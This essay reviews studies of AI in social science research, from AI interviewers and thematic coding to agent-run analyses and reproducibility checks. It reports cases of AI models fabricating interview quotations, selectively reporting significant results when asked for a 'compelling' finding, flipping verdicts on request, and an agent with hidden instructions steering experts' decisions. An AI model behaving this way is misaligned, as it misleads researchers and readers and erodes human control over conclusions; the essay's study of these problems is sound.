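The AI collected more text in about the same time because it asked more questions. Answers to the AI and to human interviewers did not differ statistically significantly in length or specificity, but the study had too few students to rule out that human interviewers get answers up to about 0.7 points more specific, which would matter. Students may have skipped questions because they felt freer to refuse a machine, or because they were tired of being probed, since seven of the 20 AI interviews used every follow-up the guide allowed.

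The study put both the human and the AI interviewers at a disadvantage. The humans had to type, so they could not use voice and facial expression, which help people to build trust. The AI was a very small model by current standards, and a stronger one might have done better. It also malfunctioned on the first day, repeating questions and once producing long irrelevant passages. The team discarded the four affected interviews and fixed the system, so the comparison covers only the repaired version.

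Wuttke and colleagues cite research by Cuevas and colleagues in which AI interviews yielded less rich material than interviews conducted by experts. Guven and colleagues would still use expert interviewers wherever a project can afford them.

In the largest comparison, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, and 17 per cent more applicants were still in the job after 30 days. People will evidently give an AI interviewer useful answers when a job depends on it. But research participants have less reason to make an effort, and recruiters only need to predict who will do well, not understand how applicants see their lives.

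In a study of thousands of people, the realistic alternative to an AI interviewer is usually a fixed question with a text box, and rarely a human interviewer. Compared with a fixed question, Austin and colleagues' AI interviewer more than doubled the number of words people wrote and drew out 0.6 to 0.75 more reasons per person, for less than a cent per interview. Participants' satisfaction hardly fell, although the interviews took longer for the same pay.

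Wuttke and colleagues' study of opinions on migration in Germany shows what such interviews can add. Supporters of two parties, the SPD and the FDP, gave fairly similar answers on a scale from easing to restricting immigration. In the interviews, however, social cohesion took up 19 per cent of what SPD supporters said, compared with 9 per cent for FDP supporters.

Participants in that study rated the AI interview at least as highly as the standard survey on most points, but many said they would prefer the standard survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. The ratings come only from people who finished. Of 1,039 people assigned to an interview, 571 remained in the analysis. The team lost about a quarter because it couldn't match their interviews to their survey answers, and many others dropped out after being told to speak instead of type. Speaking produced twice as many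 words, so a researcher who insists on it gets longer answers but probably loses those least at ease with the technology.

### Simulated respondents

Some researchers and companies want to replace interviewees with simulated respondents, which are language models that answer as if they were people. These replace participants, not researchers. Peng, Gui and colleagues tested the most ambitious version in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025, updated 2026). They built "digital twins" by giving a model one real person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the person and the twin new questions. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was 0.20. The twins were no more accurate than a model given only 14 demographic facts about the person, and their answers varied too little in 154 of the 164 outcomes. For estimating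 a group's average answer, a panel of twins was about as accurate as a random sample of ten people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than the older model used in the main tests. Better models may improve on this, but a researcher can't know whether they have for her question without asking real people. Simulated people are more useful for finding faults in an interviewer, as Ivey and colleagues used them, because their answers don't need to match any particular person's opinions.

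### The refusal of generative AI

Many qualitative researchers object more strongly to using AI for interpretation. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is an open letter on behalf of 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who co-wrote the letter, developed reflexive thematic analysis, one of the methods it defends.

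Thematic analysis looks for patterns of meaning across interviews or other texts. The researcher reads the material several times, labels passages that seem important, and builds the labels into themes. In the reflexive version, she treats her own background as a resource and examines how it affects her reading. Suppose a home worker says, "I wave at people now." A sociologist who has worked from home alone for years may hear an attempt to keep up some contact, while a colleague hears small talk. The sociologist would ask why the remark struck her, look for similar remarks, and tell readers about her own situation. Her colleague might build different themes from the same interviews without either of them being mistaken, so agreement between coders does not measure quality in this method.

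The signatories conclude that generative AI is "not methodologically congruent" with such approaches, because these need a researcher who reflects on her own position. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, summarises their three reasons: generative AI can't make meaning, qualitative research has to be done by people, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for it. The signatories accept that the last reason is more ethical than methodological. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, quotes them as calling generative AI "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis".

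The published replies mostly object to rejecting the technology totally. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), themselves qualitative researchers, fear in *Beyond Binary Positions* that outright rejection will stop their methods from developing and isolate their field. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the signatories' concerns about meaning, bias and the environment but doesn't think they justify a ban on every use. She would instead ask who has authority over the interpretation, and would distinguish analysis led by AI from analysis led by a person with AI assisting. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, point out that generative AI is not a single method and that many models are open and can be configured by researchers. They think some models can support reflexive analysis because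 those models take account of context. Goh argues that careful users of these tools are already finding that AI can make meaning.

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, wants to replace the philosophical question with a practical one, modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine thinking. He asks whether people working with a language model can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. He discusses a test in which Jowsey and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot to analyse five sets of interviews that researchers had already published on. For one set, the original team had interviewed 12 parents and 21 practitioners and found ten themes covering both groups. Copilot produced eight themes, all about the parents. It invented seven of its eight quotations, and the eighth was inaccurate.

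De Paoli blames the set-up, because the testers gave Copilot a whole dataset, asked for every step of the analysis in one prompt, and hardly tried to improve on the result. The test also dates from September 2024, and a short program can now check every quotation against the transcripts, so the test is weak evidence about what current systems can do. Invented quotations are also easier to fix than themes that miss cultural meaning. AI themes tend to match human ones well when they are descriptive but much less well when they depend on knowing a culture, and no program can check for this weakness.

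### Is the objection about quality or about the method?

One way to separate the two is to ask which objections would remain if no expert could tell an AI analysis from a good human one. Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) reject AI coding because they think it makes qualitative research less robust and trustworthy. That objection is mainly about quality, so a good enough system would remove most of it. De Paoli's test would then be the right one to use.

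The signatories' main objection would remain. If the method is for a particular person to work out what the interviews mean to her and why, then a list of themes from elsewhere is not a result of that method, however good the list is. Heidari and Mohseni make the same kind of argument about ethnography. De Paoli's question doesn't refute this position, because it is only about the output. The claim that AI can't make meaning is easier to challenge, since it is partly about what machines can do. But the signatories don't need that claim, because their argument about the method would hold even if a machine could make meaning of its own.

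De Paoli quotes the letter as wanting qualitative research in general to remain "a distinctly human practice", but its objection to AI rests on a particular method and doesn't extend to all qualitative research. In much content analysis, researchers write a codebook so that any trained coder will reach the same answer, and the coder's own history is then a source of error. The objection also doesn't clearly cover every phase of reflexive work. A researcher who has built her themes by hand could ask a model for passages that contradict them, and then read those passages herself. The signatories could reply that the model's selection would influence what she sees next. That is a real risk, but a colleague's suggestions would also influence her, and reflexive researchers know how to examine such influences.

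A researcher can ask whether she would still need to read the interviews if someone gave her a perfect list of themes. If so, she should do the interpretation herself. If not, she can delegate much of it, though she shouldn't then call the result reflexive thematic analysis. The environmental and labour objections are a separate matter, because they apply just as much to an agent that writes regression code, and the answer to them depends on how companies build and run their models.

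### Coding ten thousand answers

Suppose 10,000 residents each write a few lines about their local council, and a researcher wants to know how many express distrust. A codebook suits this task. A model can label all the answers in an hour or so, and people can check its work.

Recent studies divide this kind of coding between people and AI in different ways. Wuttke and colleagues had a language model cut their interviews into 16,034 short units and label each one by topic and type of argument, and trained researchers then checked the output against a codebook. They report high agreement, but this may be overstated because, as Wu and colleagues warn, people who start from an AI label tend to approve it too easily. Austin and colleagues had a model draw up categories of reasons and then assign them to people's answers. In a check of 300 labels, they found four clearly wrong and 16 doubtful.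 A check of this kind finds labels the model should not have given, but not those it should have given and missed.

The same model was bad at estimating how common each reason was. It rated "family and humanitarian concerns" as highly prevalent among supporters of the immigration proposal and "lack of criminal record" as only moderately prevalent. When the team counted the labels, the shares were 13.5 and 48.6 per cent respectively. A researcher can trust a chatbot to identify the main themes in her data, but not to estimate how common they are.

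To get a reliable share, she needs a random sample that people have coded without seeing the AI's labels. Say the AI marks 30 per cent of the 10,000 answers as distrustful. She has set aside another 500 answers, drawn at random from the same survey, and has both the AI and her human coders label them:

| | Humans: distrustful | Humans: not distrustful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: distrustful | 115 | 40 | 155 (31%) |
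| AI: not distrustful | 15 | 330 | 345 (69%) |
| Total | 130 (26%) | 370 (74%) | 500 |

In the sample, the AI's share is five points too high. Because the sample is random, the AI's share for the other answers is probably too high by about the same amount, so she subtracts it:

corrected share = AI share of all answers + (human share of sample − AI share of sample)

= 30 + (26 − 31) = 25 per cent

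Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and machine learning researchers call a more general version prediction-powered inference. She could report the human figure of 26 per cent, but the corrected figure uses more information. The AI marked 31 per cent of the sample and 30 per cent of the rest, which suggests that the sample happens to contain slightly too many distrustful people.

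The gain in precision depends on how often the AI and the humans disagree. Each answer in the sample scores −1 if only the AI labels it distrustful (8 per cent of answers), +1 if only the humans do (3 per cent), and 0 if they agree. The average score, −0.05, is the correction. The variance is 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05², or 0.1075. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The AI labels add almost nothing to this error because there are 10,000 of them. With the human codes alone, the variance is 0.26 × 0.74, or 0.1924, and the standard error is 2.0 points. To match 1.5 points without the AI, she would have to pay for more than 800 human codes instead of 500.

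The 95 per cent range for the corrected share runs from about 22 to 28 per cent. If she had trusted the AI alone, she would have reported a range of 29 to 31 per cent, which looks far more precise but is probably wrong. The AI also has to be fairly accurate to be worth using. If it disagreed with the humans on a fifth of the answers, the corrected share would be no more precise than the human codes alone.

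### When the model or the prompt changes the answer

The choice of model and the wording of the prompt are researcher degrees of freedom too. Results can vary even when both are held constant. When Austin and colleagues repeatedly asked a model to summarise the reasons people gave, it returned between one and 16 reasons, with a median of seven.

Suppose the council's previous, hand-coded survey found 26 per cent distrust. The researcher's first prompt gives 30 per cent, so distrust seems to have risen. A second prompt, which tells the model not to count mere complaints, gives 22 per cent, so distrust seems to have fallen. Both prompts are defensible, so a researcher who wants a particular result can choose the prompt that produces it.

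The correction removes most of that choice. If the second prompt marks 23 per cent of the sample, the corrected share is 22 + (26 − 23), again 25 per cent, and there is no clear change since the last survey. The corrected figures from two prompts won't usually agree so exactly, but both estimate the share that the human coders would have found in all the answers. The correction works only if she uses the same model and prompt for the sample as for the rest. She also needs a separate set of answers for trying out prompts, because if she adjusts the prompt until it matches the human coders on the 500, the AI will look more accurate there than it is elsewhere.

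### What the correction cannot repair

Comparisons between groups can be wrong even when the overall estimate has been corrected. Suppose half the residents are tenants and half are homeowners, and human coders would find distrust in 30 per cent of tenants and 20 per cent of homeowners. The AI marks 30 per cent of each group as distrustful, because homeowners complain at length about taxes and it mistakes their complaints for distrust. The correction gives the right overall figure, 25 per cent, but the AI labels still show no gap between the groups. The researcher can correct each group separately, but each then has only about 250 human codes, and the standard error of the gap is about 3 percentage points. If the comparison is the purpose of the study, she needs a larger human-coded sample from the start.

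The correction also treats the human codes as the truth. If the coders miss sarcasm as often as the model does, the two will agree and the correction will not remove the error. Some judgements are hard even for careful people. In Guven and colleagues' study, two coders rated how specific answers were on a five-point scale and chose the same number only 53 per cent of the time. Human coding also does not help with faults that arose before the coding began, such as distrustful residents never replying or an AI interviewer's follow-up questions suggesting the idea of distrust to people.

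The worst case is a poor category, because every figure can look good despite it. One resident writes that the council never tells anyone anything, another that it means well but can't manage money, and a third that a planning officer takes bribes. All three may count as distrustful under the codebook, and the AI and the humans may agree on nearly every answer. The researcher will then have an accurate estimate that combines complaints about secrecy, incompetence and corruption, which call for different remedies. She can avoid this by reading a few hundred answers herself before she writes the codebook, when she can still split a category in three without redoing any work.

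## Analysing data and stating the result

Once the data are clean and coded, an agent can analyse them and state whether they support the hypothesis. Rainey (2026), in *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, proposes judging such work by whether the process that leads from dataset to paper is principled, implemented and documented. It is principled if the researcher made reasonable decisions, implemented if the code carries them out, and documented if other people can easily check that the code does so. A sound design with a miscoded variable is principled but not implemented. An analysis done correctly by clicking through menus, with no record kept, is not documented, because readers cannot check it.

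Rainey, a political scientist, thinks AI clearly helps researchers implement and document their decisions. He finds it harder to assess how much it helps them make those decisions, and suspects that current models are poor at justifying the assumptions behind causal claims.

### From the variables to the verdict

This table uses the hypothesis the 73 teams tested, that immigration reduces public support for social policy, to show where an analysis requires judgement calls. The survey asked people whether government should be responsible for jobs, health care, pensions, support for the unemployed, reducing income differences and housing. The middle column lists the judgement calls, and the right-hand column lists the work that remains once somebody has made them.

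| Step | Judgement call | Remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| Build the outcome | Analyse the six policies separately or combine them? Does "probably should be" count as support? | Recode the answers |
| Measure immigration | Use the share of immigrants in the population (the stock) or recent arrivals (the flow)? | Attach the country figures to the survey |
| Choose the sample | Which countries and which years? | Drop the rest |
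| Choose the model | Which differences between people and between countries to adjust for? | Fit the regressions |
| Measure uncertainty | Which observations count as independent of each other? | Calculate standard errors and p-values |
| State the result | What pattern of estimates would count as support? | Compare the estimates with the rule |

The question about independence can decide the result. Everyone surveyed in one country in one year has the same immigration figure. A survey of 40,000 people in 20 countries therefore provides only 20 figures to compare, and a formula that treats all 40,000 people as independent will make the estimates look far more precise than they are.

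Researchers can easily forget to decide what would count as support for a hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues point out that, among the 73 human teams, the share of estimates that favoured the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' verdicts. Teams with similar results could evidently draw different conclusions.

### Forty runs of one task

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent did it 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs and no help from a person. The agents had the survey, the country figures and a description of the variables, but no analysis code. In each run, the agent first wrote a plan of at most 750 words without analysing anything. It then carried out the plan and chose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support or not testable.

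Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates over its 20 runs, and Codex produced 359. The researchers compared them with the work of 20 human teams drawn at random from the original study. The percentages below give each team or run equal weight.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of estimates per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Significantly negative | 22% | 19% | 23% |
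| Indistinguishable from zero | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Significantly positive | 19% | 4% | 16% |

Most estimates in all three groups were indistinguishable from zero. The spread of the agents' estimates on jobs, unemployment and income differences did not differ significantly from that of the human teams. The clearest gap was in the estimates for all six policies combined, where both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the agents built the combined measure more uniformly.

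The agents also varied their methods. By the researchers' measure of similarity, Codex's models were about as close to the human teams' models as one might hope a competent colleague's would be, and Claude Code's were less similar. No agent's model matched a human one on all 174 decisions the researchers coded. But the number of estimates overstates the variety, because about a third of Claude Code's models had an exact duplicate, and one model appeared 18 times.

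Claude Code tried several types of regression, and most of its plans included dropping one country at a time to see whether the result held, a check that no human plan mentioned. Both agents were more conservative about which countries to study. Half of Claude Code's runs used the 13 countries of an earlier well-known paper, compared with a quarter of the human teams, and the agents rarely included Eastern Europe. Running more types of regression on the same 13 countries won't show whether a theory about welfare states should apply to Poland, because that is a question about the theory.

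AI and human analyses may produce similar distributions of estimates but differ in quality. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) reports a study by Serafin Grundl in which AI reviewers ranked the work of three agents above that of human researchers. Two of the three reviewing models were also among those being ranked. The third, Google's Gemini, gave the same ranking, so self-preference alone doesn't explain the result, but all three may still favour the way AI writes up an analysis.

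### The same estimates, the opposite verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues then tried to bias the agents. They first told each one that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and wanted tougher immigration laws. The agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates hardly moved, and the small rise in verdicts supporting the hypothesis could easily have been due to chance.

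A direct instruction had a much larger effect on Claude Code. The researchers asked both agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis:

| | Ordinary instructions | Told to find support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: significantly negative estimates | 19% | 26% |
| Claude Code: runs with a verdict of support | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: significantly negative estimates | 23% | 25% |
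| Codex: runs with a verdict of support | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

To explain this, Alizadeh and colleagues separate two layers of an analysis. The design layer contains the choices that produce the estimates, such as the measures, the sample and the model. The verdict layer contains the rule that turns the estimates into a conclusion and the sentence that reports that conclusion. Variety in the design layer is useful because it shows how far a result depends on particular choices. Variety in the verdict layer is harmful because a researcher with many estimates and no fixed rule can choose her conclusion.

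An invented set of results shows how. Suppose an analysis gives one estimate for each policy:

| Policy | Change in support where immigration is higher, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Unemployment | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Income differences | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| Pensions | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| Health care | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| Housing | +0.01 | 0.60 |

Under one of Claude Code's plans, the hypothesis is supported only if at least four of the six estimates are negative with a p-value below 0.05. Only two are, so the paper would say: "The data do not support the hypothesis. Immigration significantly reduced support for only two of six policies." Without such a rule, the agent could write: "The data support the hypothesis. Support was lower for five of six policies, significantly so for jobs and unemployment." Every number in both versions is correct, so a reviewer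 who reran the code would find no error in either.

The rules also differ in how often they would produce a false finding. If immigration had no effect and the six estimates were independent, each estimate would have a 50 per cent chance of being negative and a 2.5 per cent chance of being both negative and significant.

| Rule for "support" | Verdict here | Chance of "support" with no real effect |
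|---|---|---|
| At least four estimates negative and significant | No support | Less than 1 in 100,000 |
| At least one estimate negative and significant | Support | 14% |
| At least five estimates negative | Support | 11% |

Real answers about the six policies come from the same people, so they are not independent, but the contrast would remain. The rule requiring four significant estimates is so strict that it would miss many real effects. Claude Code's low rate of support under ordinary instructions may therefore partly reflect strict rules, and it isn't a neutral benchmark for the truth. Someone has to decide whether a false alarm or a missed effect would be worse, because that can't be determined from the six estimates.

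Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change of verdict mainly to missing rules. Under ordinary instructions, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule, and neither of the two runs that found support had one. When told to find support, it left the rule out of 12 plans, and 18 of the 20 runs found support. At least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule must therefore have found support, but so must at least six of the eight with one, so missing rules can't be the whole explanation. The safer conclusion is that a rule gives little protection if the agent writes it after learning which result the researcher wants. The researcher should write the rule herself before the agent runs anything.

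This result comes from one dataset and one kind of instruction, Codex barely responded to that instruction, and both companies have since released stronger models. Claude Code was doing what the researchers asked, not concealing a bias. The danger is that readers of the finished paper would not see the request. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that a researcher can also prompt this kind of search in good faith, by describing a task in terms of the result she expects.

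### Code that runs and is wrong

Researchers who settle every judgement call in advance still need code that does what they decided. In the World Bank's *Rethinking coding assessment in an AI-assisted world*, staff gave AI tools an old version of the coding test they use to hire research assistants. Copilot, which in this set-up could write code but not run it, scored 56 per cent in R and 49 per cent in Stata, about as well as the median applicant. Codex and Claude Code, which could run their code, scored between 77 and 81 per cent.

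The agents lost points largely because they skipped steps that the tasks didn't strictly require, such as plotting the variables and looking for outliers and missing values. A good assistant takes these steps because she doesn't yet know what is wrong with the data. In the 1996 wave of the immigration survey, for example, a household income of 999,996 means that the person gave no answer. Plotting income would reveal a cluster of values just under a million, which an analyst who goes straight to the regression may treat as real incomes. The World Bank team also found that one agent's script, though it ran correctly, was so elaborate that it obscured what the analysis was meant to do.

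Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, measured how much running its own code helps an AI system with 40 statistical tasks in Stata, R and Python. In the first version of the study, which used two models, success rose from 79 per cent for a chatbot that only wrote the script to 97 per cent for an agent that could also run and revise it. With six models, success rose from 84 to 97 per cent. Most of the gain came from letting the chatbot revise its script.

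The failures that remained were harder to notice. Galiani and colleagues call a failure loud if the script crashes or leaves out a result, and silent if the script runs but returns a wrong number. Agents removed almost all loud failures but only about half of silent ones. Because an agent handles crashes itself, the researcher also no longer sees the crashes that used to alert her to problems.

If a project consists of 20 such tasks and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of failure, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.97 to the twentieth power, or 54 per cent. Real tasks are neither independent nor equally hard, but a researcher should expect an occasional wrong number in a long script, even if it runs without an error message.

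*AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) gives examples of silent errors. A Stata command can join two files in which the same identifier appears several times, and match the wrong records without showing a warning. A comment in the script may say that the standard errors allow for similarities within villages, while the code calculates ones that don't. Agents make such mistakes, but they are also good at catching them. Rainey describes a paper in which "N(0, 2)" meant a distribution with a variance of 2, while the software read the 2 as a standard deviation, which makes the variance 4. He thinks a person would almost never spot this and that an AI model almost always would.

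Singh and colleagues at the World Bank turned their team's code-review checklists into instructions that an agent follows the same way each time. The agent reads the code and documentation without opening the data or changing anything, and gives each problem it reports one of three labels: the agent can fix it once the researcher approves, the agent needs a fact from the researcher first, or the researcher must decide. Choices of sample and model belong to the last group. The team planted three serious errors in a small package to test the instructions, and the agent found all three. The test was easy because the team knew which errors to put on the list. Still, the labels are a practical way to stop an agent from making judgement calls while it tidies the code.

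### Checking what others have published

Agents can apply the same scrutiny to published research on a scale that people could not. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI system on 4,452 replication packages (the data and code that authors publish with an article) from five leading economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles, or 78 per cent. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which did not endorse the results.

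A discrepancy is a mismatch between what the system calculates from the package and what the article or its appendix reports. An article counts if it has even one mismatch, which may be in an appendix table that has no bearing on the conclusion, so the figure doesn't mean that 78 per cent of these articles are wrong. The more numbers a system checks in an article, the more likely it is to find a mismatch. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) targeted at most three main estimates per paper, and its AI system reproduced 87 per cent of 92 studies from start to finish. The failures came from incomplete packages.

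Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much results depend on single observations. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing one unit changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100 per cent. This too may be less serious than it sounds, because an article can report hundreds of estimates, and a tiny change can double one that is close to zero. An effect that goes from 0.001 to 0.003 has changed by 200 per cent and may still be negligible. The system can find such cases in an afternoon, but someone who knows the subject has to judge which ones matter.

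Reproducing a paper's published numbers doesn't show that they are right, because rerunning the code can repeat a mistake. Singh and colleagues cite an audit of 110 articles in leading economics and political science journals. Auditors could reproduce 85 per cent of them, but found substantive coding errors in 26, including duplicate observations and models that differed from those the papers described. Adding AI doesn't always improve such checks. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that people working with AI assessed reproducibility better than AI-led teams, but no better than people working without AI.

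Incomplete documentation can prevent AI agents from reproducing results exactly, as Alizadeh and colleagues found when they tested two agents on 72 published estimates from an earlier study of immigration and social policy. Given a description of the regression model but no code, the agents got the direction and significance right for more than 90 per cent of the estimates, but Claude Code matched fewer than 1 per cent of the published figures exactly. With the original code, both agents matched essentially all of them. Some of the gap came from choices not described in the paper or its supplement, such as how to treat the income value of 999,996. Different defensible readings changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people. The study met Rainey's standard for documentation only because its authors had also archived their code.

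### Cheap p-hacking and cheap robustness checks

A researcher whose agent fits 50 models can report all of them or only the one she likes. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, notes that coding agents make it fast and easy to search through specifications (complete sets of analytical choices), but also give researchers more freedom to make choices that readers can't see.

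The agent may itself select which result to report. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated a trial of an employment programme that had no effect, with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. They asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, subgroup and model. Four leading agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 per cent of the time, whereas a valid test of one hypothesis fixed in advance would produce one 5 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol had a rate of 88 per cent.

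Someone who tests 18 independent outcomes with no real effects has a 60 per cent chance of at least one significant result. The lowest rate is therefore roughly what an agent would get by testing every outcome once and reporting the best. A rate of 88 per cent corresponds to reporting the best of about 40 independent tests. A request for a compelling finding was enough to produce these rates, without any instruction to cheat.

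These results seem to conflict with those of Alizadeh and colleagues, whose agents hardly changed their estimates even under pressure, but the two studies were set up differently. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents one hypothesis, made them plan first and counted every estimate they produced. Gunsilius and colleagues left the hypothesis open and looked only at the result the agent chose to report. Both findings can hold, because an agent can produce an unbiased set of estimates and still report a misleading one.

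Because an agent is a program, researchers can measure this selection in a way they can't with a person. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun it from the start on many random parts of the data. They note how often it chooses the same analysis when that analysis looks at least as significant as it originally did, and how often when it looks less so. If the agent reported a p-value of p, and the two frequencies are a and b, then

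corrected p-value = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose the agent reported p = 0.03 and chose the same analysis in 60 per cent of the favourable reruns but only 25 per cent of the others. The corrected value is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.2425), or about 0.07, which is no longer significant. If the two frequencies had been equal, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5 per cent. On the immigration data, one agent that explicitly tried to restrain its own search still chose its analysis 2.4 times as often when the result was significant as overall.

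The method requires many reruns, and it assumes that the researcher wrote her instructions before seeing any results. If she reads the output, dislikes it and asks for something else, the correction does not account for her role in selecting the result. A researcher using an agent can therefore still p-hack in the ordinary way, and doing so now takes minutes.

Cheap AI labour also lets readers and journals run a multiverse analysis, which tests every reasonable specification and shows the full range of results. Jessica (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, calls it trivial to turn any paper into one. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, did this for ten papers from a leading management journal. One agent listed the possible choices for each paper, and another ruled out the invalid ones before anyone had seen an estimate. A third ran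 the remaining analyses, and a fourth checked the third's work. The process produced 1,755 estimates across the ten papers and cost tens of dollars per paper.

The published effects mostly kept their direction but often lost their significance. Only two of the ten papers had a published result that kept both in more than half of the valid specifications. Five papers claimed a robustness that their own data did not support. Sometimes this was because the authors had counted observations as independent at a finer level than the one at which the treatment varied, the same question of independence that arose in the immigration survey.

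Such a test shifts the judgement to deciding which choices are valid. The share of results that survive depends on these decisions, and in three papers the agent that screened the choices rejected the authors' preferred one as invalid. An author who wants her finding to look robust can likewise declare the awkward alternatives unreasonable. The list of choices may also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from the AI analyses in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) did not fit the standard list, and that one of the missing choices changed a conclusion.

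Asking more agents for their opinion cannot replace this screening. In a pilot with 150 agents, Gao and Xiao found that written AI reviews barely changed how much the agents disagreed. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, their estimates converged, but largely because the agents imitated those reports. A researcher who saw only the final round would have mistaken the agreement for confirmation of the estimates.

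AI agents have made it easier both to p-hack and to check for p-hacking, and which effect matters more depends mostly on who can get the data. If an article comes with its data and code, a sceptical reader can find out in an evening, for tens of dollars, whether the result was one lucky specification among hundreds. An author who knows this has less to gain from searching for one. But many social scientists work with tax records, medical files or interviews that they can't share. In those cases, agents have made p-hacking easier but outsiders can't check for it, so readers depend on a plan and a decision rule that the author filed before she saw the results.

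## Keeping the decision in human hands

A plan that a researcher files in advance proves that she committed to her choices before she saw the results, but not that she made those choices herself. She may have asked an agent which method to use, read two persuasive paragraphs and agreed. In that case she formally made the decision, but whether she made it in any fuller sense depends on what she would have chosen if the agent had recommended something else.

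### Who appears to decide

The largest set of figures on who makes the decisions comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished), and Claude made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

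This resembles the division of work that most social scientists say they want. But the categories come from software development, and in research an execution decision can change the finding. A line of code that drops the fastest survey respondents, for example, would probably count as execution. Only 13 per cent of the sessions produced analysis or prose, and the figures leave out sessions in which Claude ran without a user present.

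Users also had few opportunities to step in. A typical session had about four turns. Claude took around ten actions per user message and wrote an average of 2,400 words of output per turn. It took about 16 actions per message when it made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions, and about eight when users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

Even the 70 per cent may overstate how much users decided. If Claude recommends a method and the user replies, "Yes, do that," the transcript contains a human decision, but the user might have approved the opposite recommendation just as readily. To find out, researchers would have to vary the recommendation and see whether the decision changes.

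### A coin flip behind the advice

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), most people assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They asked 50 professional analysts to use Claude Code and an invented dataset to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all its farms or discontinue it. The board considered the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent, but hadn't defined productivity.

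The analysts had to make four analytical decisions and then a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the two defensible options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Compare the farms' levels and adjust for other differences |
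| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally | By how much each produces |
| What to recommend | Roll out the service | Discontinue it |

Each analytical choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial. Weighting alone could decide whether the estimate clears the board's threshold. In an invented example, the service raises productivity by 6 per cent on 80 small farms and by 1 per cent on 20 large ones, and the large farms grow four fifths of the crop. The average gain is 5 per cent if every farm counts equally, which is above the threshold, but 2 per cent if farms are weighted by production, which is below it.

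For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not to alter the data, and to abandon the option if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

On the four analytical decisions, they chose the option that the coin had selected 86 per cent of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50 per cent, so some of the matches were luck. Suppose the agent's advice settled a share *d* of the decisions and the analysts made the rest as they would have anyway. They would then match the coin every time in the first group and half the time in the second:

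d + (1 − d) ÷ 2 = 0.86, so d = 0.72

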